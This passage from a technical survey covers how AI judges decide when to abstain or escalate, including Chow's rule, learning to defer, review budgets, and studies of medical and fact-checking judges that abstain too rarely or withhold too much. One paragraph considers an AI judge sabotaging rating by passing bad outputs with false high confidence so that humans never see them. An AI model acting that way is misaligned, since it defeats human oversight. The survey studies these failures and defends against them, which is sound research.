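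The rule also works when some mistakes are worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a version for any set of losses, in which the judge chooses the verdict with the lowest expected loss and abstains if abstaining has a lower one. Suppose an overseer screens replies for harm. The loss is 10 for clearing a harmful reply, 1 for flagging a harmless one and 0.5 for abstaining. If the chance of harm is $q$, the expected loss is $10q$ for clearing the reply and $1-q$ for flagging it. The overseer should therefore clear the reply if $q$ is below 5%, flag it if $q$ is above 50%, and abstain in between. Because clearing a harmful reply is the worse mistake, the overseer needs to be 95% sure to clear a reply but only 50% sure to flag one.

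### Error against coverage

A stricter threshold lowers coverage and may also lower the error rate among the verdicts the judge still gives. A developer can plot this error rate against coverage at every threshold to see how many errors the judge avoids for each verdict it withholds.

Suppose an AI judge gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right and abstains where it is least confident. In the ideal case, which *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses as a benchmark, the judge is more confident in every right verdict than in any wrong one. The error rate among the verdicts it gives is then zero at any coverage (the share of comparisons it decides) up to 80%. Above that, it can add only wrong verdicts, so the error rate rises to 11% at 90% coverage and 20% at full coverage. If the judge's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the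 error rate is 20% at every coverage, and abstaining discards verdicts without making the rest more accurate. Real judges fall somewhere between these cases, depending on how well their confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones.

Ranking is different from calibration. A judge is calibrated if, for example, the verdicts it gives with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. A judge that reports 75% for every case and is right on three quarters of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which verdicts to withhold. A developer can also correct an overconfident judge by replacing each "99%" with 80% and each "90%" with 60%. The order of the cases stays the same, so the judge accepts the same cases at any given coverage and the curve doesn't move. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on image classifiers, a standard recalibration method made the confidence figures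 more accurate but left the distance from the ideal curve largely unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks, which does reorder the cases, reduced that distance the most.

How an AI judge's confidence is measured affects how well it separates right verdicts from wrong ones. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had four language models compare pairs of answers on three benchmarks and measured how often a randomly chosen right verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5. Confidence that the models stated as a number scored 0.45 to 0.50. The probability that each model internally assigned to its chosen label scored 0.66 to 0.80, and averaging that probability over both orders of the two answers gave 0.69 to 0.82. For one model on one benchmark, stated confidence had the smallest calibration error of the three measures but gave the worst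 ranking of right verdicts over wrong ones.

Calibration still matters for placing the threshold. Chow's rule with $c = 0.25$ works only if verdicts reported at 75% confidence are correct 75% of the time. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), the rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and separate thresholds for each possible verdict can do better. For example, an AI judge that is overconfident only when it marks solutions correct would need a higher threshold for "correct" than for "incorrect".

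Both ranking and calibration can get worse when the cases change. Rabanser and Papernot found that the curve moved further from the ideal as test images became less like the training images, because the model no longer abstained on the hard ones. A curve measured on an older model's outputs may therefore be too optimistic for a newer model's.

### The cost of the next step

So far $c$ has been a given number, but abstaining has no price of its own. Its cost is that of whatever happens next. If the case goes to another overseer, someone has to pay for the second look, and the second overseer may also be wrong. Let $f$ be the price of escalation, measured in wrong verdicts, and $e$ the second overseer's error rate on the escalated cases. Then

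$$c = f + e.$$

If escalation carries a penalty of 0.1 and the second overseer errs on 15% of the escalated cases, $c$ is 0.25 and the first overseer should answer when it is at least 75% sure. If the second overseer errs on 40% of them, $c$ is 0.5 and abstaining never helps. The relevant error rate is the one on escalated cases, which are usually harder than average. A specialist who is right 95% of the time on ordinary work may be right only 60% of the time on the cases a good first overseer escalates.

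The cost of abstaining can also differ from case to case, so *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as $c(x)$, a function of the case $x$. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that if escalation is free, the first overseer should hand over exactly those cases on which the second is at least as likely to be right. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) allows for several experts, human or model, each with its own cost. Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1 and an AI judge is 60% sure about a medical answer, so its own verdict has an expected cost of 0.40. Asking a nurse who costs 0.05 and errs 30% of the time has an expected total cost of 0.35. For a doctor who costs 0.20 and errs 5% of the time, the total is 0.25, so the case should go to the doctor even though the doctor costs more to consult.

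Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested escalation on a realistic task at Google DeepMind, in which an AI judge and human raters checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by the language model Gemini. The AI judge searched the web, reached a verdict 50 times per sentence and reported the most common one. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with that verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, against 80.6% for the majority vote of the human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI judge was right 60.5% of the time and the humans 71.3%. Giving those sentences to the humans raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones would probably be somewhat smaller.

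The humans made about 11 fewer errors than the AI judge per 100 escalated sentences. Escalating a sentence was therefore worthwhile only if it cost less than 11% of what it was worth paying to avoid a wrong verdict. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average, and raters completed about 25 an hour, so removing each error took roughly two hours of paid work. This may be too much to pay for one label among a million in a training set, but it would be cheap for a verdict that could keep a dangerous model from being released.

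### When no stronger overseer exists

Escalating a case makes sense only if someone else is more likely to be right. As AI systems improve, humans will be able to correct AI judges on fewer cases, and in some fields there may eventually be none. If neither humans nor other models do better than chance on a case, escalating it carries an expected loss of at least 0.5, and the first overseer might as well guess. Abstaining can then help only if it leads to something other than a second opinion, such as gathering more evidence or delaying a release.

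An AI judge that is more accurate than humans on average can still be less accurate on some cases. The AI judge in Jain and colleagues' study was 7 points more accurate than the human majority overall but worse on about 15% of the sentences. Developers therefore need to compare the two on the cases that are hard for the AI judge before deciding whether it should abstain on them. They also need to repeat the comparison, because the result can change. The accuracy of individual ratings on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7% in a later round, when the raters had more practice.

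Jain and colleagues give two further reasons for keeping humans involved. Humans are by definition more accurate about human preferences, and capable AI judges might deliberately sabotage the rating process. Chow's rule doesn't protect against sabotage if the confidence score comes from the judge itself. The judge could pass a bad output with high confidence, and no human would see the case. Sending humans a random sample of confident verdicts as well would make this harder.

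The second overseer also has to reach its own view. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, warns that raters who receive a persuasive explanation from an AI assistant might always defer to it. If they do, their error rate on escalated cases will match the AI judge's, and the developer pays for a second review that corrects no errors. In Jain and colleagues' study, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better than unassisted raters when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong. Raters who saw only its search results and quotations did better than unassisted raters when the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong. It seems best to escalate a case with its evidence but without the first verdict.

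### What happens to an abstained case

Escalation is only one way developers can handle a case on which a judge abstains, and their choice can determine whether a model is released. For example, an AI judge might screen 1,000 replies from a new model. It gives a verdict on 900, finding 27 of them harmful, and abstains on the other 100, of which 30 are in fact harmful. The developer will release the model if at most 5% of its replies are harmful, and also uses the verdicts to train a reward model.

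| What the developer does with the 100 | Measured harm rate | Release? | What the reward model learns from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalates or gathers evidence until all are settled correctly | 5.7% | No | Which replies are harmful |
| Drops them | 3.0% | Yes | Nothing |
| Records each as 50% harmful | 7.7% | No | That such replies are borderline |
| Counts them as harmful | 12.7% | No | To penalise replies that the judge can't assess |
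| Counts them as harmless | 2.7% | Yes | To reward replies that the judge can't assess |

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested escalation during training. A fast reward model compared pairs of answers and passed those it was uncertain about to DeepSeek-R1, a slower and stronger model. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can judge answers correctly despite differences in style, the reward model alone was right on 68% of pairs and DeepSeek-R1 on 88%. Escalating the most uncertain 44% of pairs gave 82% accuracy, while escalating the same number at random gave 77%.

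The effect on the systems they trained was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the trained system's win rate was 28.1% without escalation, 28.5% when about 18% of comparisons were sent to DeepSeek-R1 at random, and 29.8% when a similar share was selected by uncertainty. On another benchmark, the best random run matched the best uncertainty-based one. DeepSeek-R1 also took longer on uncertain pairs. In one test that escalated a quarter of the pairs, the whole run took 540 seconds with uncertain pairs and 361 seconds with random ones. Hard cases can therefore raise both parts of $c$, the resources the second look uses and the chance that it is wrong.

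Xu and colleagues escalated a pair to a stronger judge only when their reward model was uncertain because the pair was unlike anything in its training data. They did not escalate when the uncertainty came from human disagreement about similar pairs, since a stronger judge may have little to add in those cases.

An overseer that abstains may be able to decide once it has the missing document or the answer to a follow-up question. Evidence can also make escalation more useful. When Jain and colleagues' raters had the AI's search results and quotations, their majority vote on the 280 escalated sentences reached 84.5% accuracy, and overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Part of this gain may come from practice, because many of these raters could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a comparison run at the same time with separate groups, the evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from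 69.3% to 73.3%. It made no significant difference in the later round with more practised raters. Gathering evidence also takes time, which matters more for a release than for a training set.

In the table, dropping the replies on which the judge abstained lets through a model that should have failed, because harm was ten times as common in those replies as in the ones the judge decided. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) send a comparison to a stronger judge when a cheap one is not confident enough, and leave it out if no judge is. This removed about a fifth of one set of chatbot comparisons from the results. A reward model trained without the dropped cases will still have to score similar outputs later, and will do so by extrapolating from easier cases.

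A soft label records a probability instead of a winner. When DeepSeek-R1 called a pair tied, Xu and colleagues entered a probability of ½. Entering ½ for an abstention would treat it as a tie too. Suppose A wins nine of ten comparisons against B, and raters abstain on ten more. Entering the abstentions as ½ lowers A's average from 90% to 70% and shrinks its lead in the Bradley–Terry model from 2.2 to 0.85.

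Raters for *Llama 2* (2023), a language model from Meta, had to pick one of two responses and then say how much better it was. The lowest level was "negligibly better/unsure". This option records some of the doubt that a plain forced choice would hide, but it puts near-ties and abstentions in the same category.

A default turns an abstention into a verdict, so abstaining has the same consequences as giving that verdict. If a reply counts as harmful whenever the overseer abstains, then abstaining in effect flags the reply. This default may be the right choice when letting harm through is much worse than a false alarm, but the option to abstain then adds nothing to the decision except a record that the overseer was unsure.

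Treating an abstention as a rejection during training pushes the AI system towards outputs that its overseers can check, but it also discourages correct answers that they can't follow. Treating it as an acceptance seems more dangerous, because this rewards the system for outputs that overseers can't understand, and a more capable system will have more ways to produce them. Debates between AI systems need a similar default for when the judge can't name a winner.

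Default scores for abstentions and ties can also distort measurements. Jain and colleagues let raters choose "can't confidently assess" but scored that response as wrong, so their accuracy figures understate how often the raters were right when they gave a verdict. They also counted a sentence as inaccurate when the raters' votes tied.

### Training a judge to defer

The simplest way to set up escalation is to train the first judge as well as possible, estimate how often the other overseer is right, and send each case to whichever is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can waste some of the first judge's training. Suppose a small AI judge rates answers about contracts and poems, and a lawyer gets all the contract cases right. Trained on its own, the judge might reach 75% accuracy on both subjects, then send the contracts to the lawyer and still get a quarter of the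 poems wrong. Training that took the lawyer into account could have skipped contracts and perhaps brought the judge to 90% on poems.

Learning to defer gives the judge this knowledge. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of possible verdicts and train the judge on cases for which they have both the right answer and the expert's answer. The loss on a case $x$ with right answer $y$ is

$$-\log P(y \mid x) \;-\; \mathbb{1}[\text{expert right}]\,\log P(\text{defer} \mid x),$$

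where $P$ is the probability that the judge gives to each option and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. When the expert was wrong, only the first term remains and the judge learns the right answer. When the expert was right, the judge can lower its loss by raising the probability of either option. Developers can give the first term less weight on those cases, which leaves the judge freer to concentrate on the expert's mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag prove that a judge that minimises the unweighted loss makes the best possible choice between answering and deferring, provided that it is flexible enough and has enough data.

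Training the first judge to defer to an expert should help most when that judge is small or has little data, because a large model may be able to learn to judge both contracts and poems. The method also assumes that the expert's abilities stay the same. If the human raters improve as much as Jain and colleagues' raters did, the judge will be deferring based on how well they used to rate. A judge that never learned to assess contracts will also be of little use on them when the lawyer is unavailable.

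### A limited review budget

Chow's rule assumes that the second overseer can take every case worth escalating, but human reviewers usually can't. Suppose an AI judge gives 10,000 verdicts a day, and 2,000 of them fall below the 75% confidence threshold that Chow's rule sets. If the reviewers have time for only 500, the threshold has to drop, perhaps to 60%, so that only 500 cases fall below it. The other 1,500 verdicts stand even though they were worth reviewing.

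Franc and colleagues prove that the best policy is for the judge to answer when its expected error is below some threshold, whether the aim is to minimise total cost, to minimise errors at a required coverage, or to maximise coverage without exceeding a given error rate. Only the way of finding the threshold differs. Developers often find it easier to name an error rate or a review budget than a value for $c$. If many cases sit exactly at the threshold, as can happen when a judge reports only round numbers, the best policy may require answering a random share of them.

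A fixed budget for abstentions makes the threshold for abstaining depend on the day's cases. On a day with many hard cases, the judge will have to give verdicts on some that it would have left undecided the day before. The error rate of its verdicts will rise, even though neither the judge nor the reviewers have changed.

When a developer can predict where reviewers do well, it should rank cases for review by the expected gain in accuracy, because the AI judge's least confident cases are not always the ones where review helps most. If the judge and the reviewer each have a 55% chance of being right about a case, review gains nothing on average. If the judge has a 70% chance on another case and the reviewer has a 95% chance, review raises the chance of a correct verdict by 25 percentage points.

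### Reporting probabilities instead

An overseer could always report a probability instead of choosing between answering and abstaining. This keeps information that an abstention loses, since an overseer with a 75% threshold abstains at both 52% and 74% confidence. It also lets users of the same data set their own thresholds. A content filter might act on a 30% chance of harm, while a researcher who wants clean training data might keep only verdicts above 95%.

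Training can use probabilities without a threshold. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small language model on maths problems. The reward was a larger model's estimate of the chance that each answer was correct, calibrated beforehand on 1,024 answers with known results. The small model's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the answer key gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave almost no improvement. An uncertain judge doesn't need to abstain in this scheme, because a probability near the average for answers to the same problem hardly changes the model.

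The scheme worked less well on hard problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the small model mostly failed, the judge gave the model's answers a 28% chance of being correct on average, but only 17% were correct. The final accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when they trained with the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance. Their training method compares each answer with the average for the same problem, so an overestimate that applied equally to all the answers would cancel out. It would still affect a release decision that relied on the 28% figure.

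Someone has to set a threshold whenever a probability leads to an action, because a developer must either release a model or hold it back, and a website must either delete a comment or keep it. The reported probabilities must also be accurate enough to use. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence in its comparisons differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by about 21 percentage points on average. The gap was 41 points for the smaller Mistral-7B, and both models were overconfident. Unskilled human annotators also tend to overestimate themselves. Probabilities also can't show why an overseer is unsure, since a rater who can't read either answer may report 50%, just like one who finds them equally good.

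Chow's rule requires the overseer to know $c$, but a rater rarely knows how accurate the specialists are or how much work they already have. Jain and colleagues asked their raters to try to avoid "can't confidently assess", which each rater could interpret differently. If raters report probabilities instead, the developer can apply the threshold itself and change it when the specialists improve or fall behind. Where raters find probabilities too difficult, the developer can put the threshold in the instructions, for example by asking them to abstain if they expect to be wrong more than one time in four.

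## Whether AI judges abstain when they are told they may

Instructions about when to abstain help only if the overseer follows them. In 2026, several groups of researchers let AI judges withhold a verdict and counted how often they did. Most judges in a medical test hardly ever abstained, and judges in a fact-checking test often took a side when the evidence conflicted. Some larger open-weight judges made the opposite mistake and withheld verdicts that the evidence supported.

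### Ten physicians and nine models

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) gave physicians and AI judges the same rating task, called MedQADE. It used 3,800 flashcards, each with one gap to fill, from which German medical students prepare for their state examination. Five language models filled the gaps, producing 19,000 answers. Ten physicians and nine models then labelled answers "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". All the raters could see the flashcard's own answer, and they were told to abstain only if they lacked the medical expertise to judge with confidence.

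Each model rated every answer. All ten physicians rated the answers to the same 200 questions. Two physicians rated the answers to each remaining question, and a third joined if those two left any label unsettled. The physicians also rated each question's difficulty, and the researchers sorted the questions into four groups by average difficulty rating.

| Rater | Agreement with physicians | Abstentions, easiest questions | Second group | Third group | Hardest questions |
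|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 0.71 | 2.68% | 4.73% | 5.97% | 13.74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.69 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.62 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.60 | 0.08% | 0% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0% | 0.16% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.56 | 0.51% | 0.54% | 0.45% | 0.50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
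| GPT-5 Nano | 0.54 | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.21% | 1.38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.44 | 4.86% | 3.71% | 3.57% | 3.62% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.33 | 5.26% | 7.65% | 6.99% | 7.50% |

Agreement here means Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. The physicians' 0.71 is the average of each physician's agreement with the majority of the other nine.

The median physician abstained five times as often on the hardest questions as on the easiest. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of all answers, and the two that agreed best with the physicians never abstained. The two models that abstained most often also agreed least with the physicians, and they don't seem to have concentrated their abstentions on the hard questions. Qwen3-4B abstained slightly less on the hardest questions than on the easiest, and Gemma 3 4B's rate levelled off after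 the first group. GPT-5 Nano came closest to the physicians' pattern, but it abstained on only 11 of the 800 hardest answers.

Gemini 3 Flash rated every answer and matched the physicians' majority on 88% of them. A typical physician matched the others equally often, but only on answers that the physician had chosen to judge. The best judges therefore arguably had little reason to abstain, though no abstention marked the roughly one in eight answers on which Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the majority. Models also did worse on the hard questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash filled 76% of the gaps correctly in the easiest group and 47% in the hardest, yet as a judge it abstained on only 10 of 19,000 answers. This may partly be because judging is easier than answering when the flashcard's answer is visible. Philipp and colleagues did not test whether raters abstained on answers that they would have judged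 wrongly.

The prompt may also have discouraged abstention. Physicians and models received the same guidelines, except that the models' version began by telling them they had medical knowledge and experience in marking exam questions. It then let them abstain only if they lacked medical expertise, which contradicted that role. A prompt that asked them to abstain below a stated chance of being right could have produced a different result. The researchers also used mostly small or inexpensive models, at the lowest reasoning settings available. Physicians' own abstention rates varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 7% to 41% on the hardest questions, so there is no single human rate for a judge to match.

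### Taking a side when the evidence conflicts

The fact-checking test in *Cherry-pick Override* depends less on whether a judge will report that it doesn't know the answer. Xu gave judges a claim together with the evidence that professional annotators had collected, so they did not have to search for it. Judges could decline to take a side by choosing "conflicting evidence" or "not enough evidence" instead of "supported" or "refuted".

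The main test used 150 claims that the AVeriTeC dataset labels as conflicting. One claim was that "chain migration" lets an immigrant to the United States bring in dozens of relatives. According to the evidence, nobody can sponsor an aunt, uncle or cousin directly, but a naturalised citizen can sponsor a parent, who can later sponsor siblings. A panel of three AI judges ruled by majority that the claim was "refuted", with an average confidence of 91%.

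The panel took a side on 28 of the 150 claims, or 18.7%. Xu then tested four newer models individually. Mistral Small 4 took a side on 21.3% of the claims, GPT-5.6 Terra on 29.3%, Claude Sonnet 5 on 30.0% and gpt-oss-120b on 48.0%. The four judges also made this mistake when the evidence was insufficient rather than conflicting, taking a side between 9% and 29% of the time on 35 other claims for which the right label was "not enough evidence".

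These rates came from a prompt that strongly encouraged "conflicting". The prompt described four situations that call for the label, told judges not to label such cases "refuted", and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". When Xu replaced all this with the four labels and a short description of each, every judge took a side on 59–64% of the conflicting claims. Judges therefore used the option much less when it was merely listed than when the prompt explained when to use it.

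The labels are uncertain. Xu planned an independent check but completed only a trial round, in which two people reviewed 20 claims. One would have kept the "conflicting" label on three claims and the other on two, with no overlap. A reasonable fact-checker might also call the chain migration claim supported, since the indirect route exists. Some of the judges' supposed errors may therefore be defensible verdicts. The rates can also depend on which service hosts the model. Two services running gpt-oss-120b with the same prompt returned different verdicts on 22% of the claims.

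### Recognising a conflict without acting on it

To check whether judges took a side because they had missed the conflict, Xu started a new conversation with each judge and showed it the same claim and evidence without its earlier verdict. Xu then asked whether the evidence contained both substantial support and substantial refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. On claims where the judges had correctly taken a side, Terra reported a conflict only 7.5% of the time and Sonnet 11.6%, so they weren't simply answering yes to every claim.

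The check was not valid for the other two judges, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4. Xu had required in advance that a judge confirm at least 70% of the conflicts it had itself reported as verdicts, and these two confirmed only 56% and 54%. It therefore remains unclear whether they noticed the conflicts they did not report.

In another test, the judges first listed the evidence for and against each claim, then gave a verdict with that list in front of them. GPT-5.6 Terra still took a side on 27 conflicting claims, and in 18 of these its list included evidence for the other side. The same was true of 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33 one-sided verdicts.

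These judges could find the opposing evidence, but that doesn't prove they ignored a conflict they had recognised, because a direct question about conflict draws attention to evidence the judge may not have considered when it gave its verdict. A judge may also notice evidence on both sides and decide that one side is much stronger, just as a doctor might reject a treatment that failed in nine trials and worked in one. The word "substantial" in the question makes this second explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

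Xu examined gpt-oss-120b's word probabilities at the point where it wrote its verdict. In 57 cases where it had wrongly taken a side, "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely words. The judge had written out its reasoning first, so the verdict only repeated a conclusion it had already reached. The internal label probabilities that separated right from wrong verdicts in *SCOPE* may therefore be less useful for judges that reason in writing before they answer.

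### What the remedies left over

Xu tried several remedies on the panel. The table shows how often the panel took a side on the 150 conflicting claims and how often it was right on 100 claims that the dataset labels as supported or refuted.

| Rule for the panel | Took a side on conflicting claims | Right on one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no "conflicting" label | 88.7% | 95% |
| Majority vote, with the label | 18.7% | 78% |
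| One vote for "conflicting" is enough | 10.0% | 67% |
| Take a side only at 90% average confidence or more | 10.7% | 65% |
| One of the panel's models, in a separate run, checks each part of the claim for conflict | 10.0% | 65% |
| That check plus an 85% confidence threshold | 8.7% | 64% |

Adding the label made by far the largest difference. Each later remedy still left at least 13 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims and lost 11 to 14 correct verdicts on other claims. This trade-off is worse when conflicting claims are rarer. They made up more than half of Xu's sample but only 38 of the 500 claims in the dataset's development set, where 427 are supported or refuted. In 1,000 claims with the development set's mix, letting one vote for "conflicting" decide would prevent about 7 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims but lose about 94 correct verdicts. Developers should therefore estimate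 how common conflicting claims are before making a judge more cautious.

Majority voting can also hide the fact that a judge declined to take a side. The panel's votes were complete for 27 of its 28 one-sided verdicts. Of these, 14 were unanimous, and in the other 13 two judges outvoted a third that had declined to take a side. Recording the dissent would have flagged those 13 verdicts, but not the 14 in which all three judges made the same mistake.

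When an AI judge fails to abstain, asking a different model may not help much, because the second model often makes the same error. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with Jev, a judge that returns only probabilities. On the errors in which Jev was most confident, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repeated Jev's answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The vendors' more expensive models repeated those errors too.

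Making judges list the evidence first had mixed results. It reduced how often GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on conflicting claims from 29% to 18%, or 17 fewer claims. But the model also wrongly called 11 more of the 100 one-sided claims conflicting, so much of the improvement came from using that label more often on both kinds of claims. Gpt-oss-120b took a side on 14 fewer conflicting claims without mislabelling more one-sided ones, though it still took a side on 39% of conflicting claims. Claude Sonnet 5 took a side on 12 fewer conflicting claims and mislabelled 3 more one-sided ones, and Mistral Small 4 did not improve.

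### Why a judge might prefer to answer

Developers may have trained models to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that standard training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a chance $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so it should guess however small $p$ is.

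*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai et al., *Nature*, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's, so a developer who compared only accuracy would choose o4-mini, even though GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors.

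Some evidence from training supports this explanation. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a set of questions, more than 35,000 of which had no definite answer, such as what dose to give a dog of unstated weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it, and often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. A comparison of Tülu 3 models saved at successive stages of training also showed that rewarding verifiably correct answers made them worse at abstaining.

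*AbstentionBench* covers models from 2024 and early 2025, and later results are less uniform. Ren and colleagues gave models hard maths problems and told them to consider whether they could solve each one. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 0 out of 100 for recognising its own limits, while the ordinary version scored 85. But GPT-5 mini, also a reasoning model, had the highest score, 90. Gemini 3 Flash, which never abstained as a medical judge in MedQADE, scored 71, so it can abstain under other instructions, though answering a maths problem is a different task from judging someone else's answer.

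The argument about scoring fits MedQADE better than it fits *Cherry-pick Override*. An accuracy benchmark gives no credit for "I don't know", and a model that has learned to avoid that reply might also avoid "abstain" as a judge. But "conflicting" earns full credit on a fact-checking benchmark whenever it is the right label, so avoiding it would not improve a judge's accuracy. Scoring could explain the one-sided verdicts only if models had learned a general habit of giving definite answers. Xu mentions the explanation but did not test it.

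If scoring is part of the problem, developers could give partial credit for abstaining and tell the model how much. Kalai and colleagues propose scoring a right answer 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention $t$. A model should then answer only when its chance of being right is above $t$, which is Chow's rule with $c = 1-t$. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the credit rose, but at credits of 0.75 and 0.9 they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Fewer than 75% and 90% of the answers they gave were right, respectively, so they were still guessing too often.

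More abstentions under a stated scoring rule don't show that a model is following the rule. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the model must be able to abstain, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the rule's threshold. Offering an "abstain" button meets only the first requirement.

AI judges can also affect whether other models learn to abstain. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), researchers trained a model using verdicts from AI judges that had no reference answers. They conclude that judges of the size they tested must be made strict before a model trained on their verdicts will learn to abstain. A lenient judge accepts some wrong guesses, so guessing earns the model more reward than saying "I don't know".

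### Judges that withhold too much

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger judges are better at deciding when to withhold a verdict. They ran the test in November with four open-weight judges on 300 AVeriTeC claims. The judges received the annotators' evidence mixed with passages about other claims. In the table, a judge "decided" a claim if it answered "supported", "refuted" or "conflicting".

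| Judge | Claims decided | Right among those decided | Right among all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 203 | 75% | 186 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 146 | 81% | 156 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 159 | 76% | 157 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 79 | 72% | 99 |

The larger Qwen model decided far fewer claims than the smaller one and was only slightly more accurate on those it decided. Most of the loss was on supported claims. The smaller model correctly marked 72 of these 105 claims and the larger one only 44, while they did almost equally well on refuted claims. The larger model seems to have required more evidence before marking a claim as supported. Nemotron decided only about a quarter of the claims but had the highest error rate on those it decided. If it had abstained on the claims it was most likely to get wrong, its remaining verdicts should have been much more reliable.

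These judges used "not enough information" freely but almost never used "conflicting" correctly. They identified 7, 1, 1 and 0 of the 45 conflicting claims, in the order of the table. Xu's four judges, whose prompt explained the label with examples, identified between 37% and 72% of theirs. The models also differed, so the prompts may not fully explain the gap, but a judge can readily answer "not enough information" and still fail to recognise conflicting information.

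Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the annotators' evidence and left only passages about other claims. The two Qwen judges, and multi-step procedures built from the same models, still decided 7–14% of the claims. Some of these verdicts may have been right, because a model's training can supply facts that the passages don't contain. But a developer who wants verdicts based on the supplied evidence would want the judge to abstain on these claims.

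A judge can abstain too often as well as too rarely, because missing information doesn't always prevent a verdict. Suppose a medical guideline recommends treatment for patients with at least three of five risk factors. If a patient has three and the record doesn't mention the other two, the answer is already yes. If the record shows only two, the answer may depend on the missing facts. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tested models on clinical cases of both kinds. Premature judgements were more common than unnecessary abstentions, but models and prompts that produced fewer of one tended to produce more of the other. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of checking whether a conclusion holds for every possible value of the missing facts. If this explanation is right, encouraging a judge to abstain will mostly replace premature judgements with unnecessary abstentions.

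None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and the studies of MedQADE and AVeriTeC switched reasoning off or kept it low for most of their judges. Developers therefore need to test their own judge with the prompt they plan to use. They could take seeded items, remove the deciding evidence from half of them, and count how often the judge gives a verdict when that evidence is missing and how often it abstains when the evidence is present.

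## AI judges that answer only above a confidence threshold

Developers can make an AI judge abstain even if it rarely does so on its own. They collect a verdict and a confidence score for every case, then discard any verdict whose score is below a threshold. Under Chow's rule, they would set the threshold by weighing the harm of an error against the burden of escalating a case, but AI judges' confidence scores are often too poorly calibrated for this rule. Several research groups have therefore used a few hundred cases with known answers to set the threshold for a target error rate. Under certain assumptions, this limits how often the accepted verdicts will be wrong.

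### Setting the threshold

A developer first chooses a confidence score that ranks right verdicts above wrong ones as well as possible. The judge then gives a verdict and a score on every case in a calibration set of cases with known answers. For each candidate threshold, the developer counts how many verdicts score at or above it and how many of those are wrong, then calculates the highest error rate plausibly consistent with these counts. The developer picks the lowest threshold for which this upper bound is below the target error rate. On new cases, the judge abstains whenever its score is below the threshold.

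The bound allows for luck. Suppose that the target is 5% and the accepted calibration verdicts contain no errors. If the true error rate were exactly 5%, the chance of such a clean result would be

$$0.95^{58} \approx 5.1\% \text{ with 58 verdicts, and} \quad 0.95^{59} \approx 4.8\% \text{ with 59.}$$

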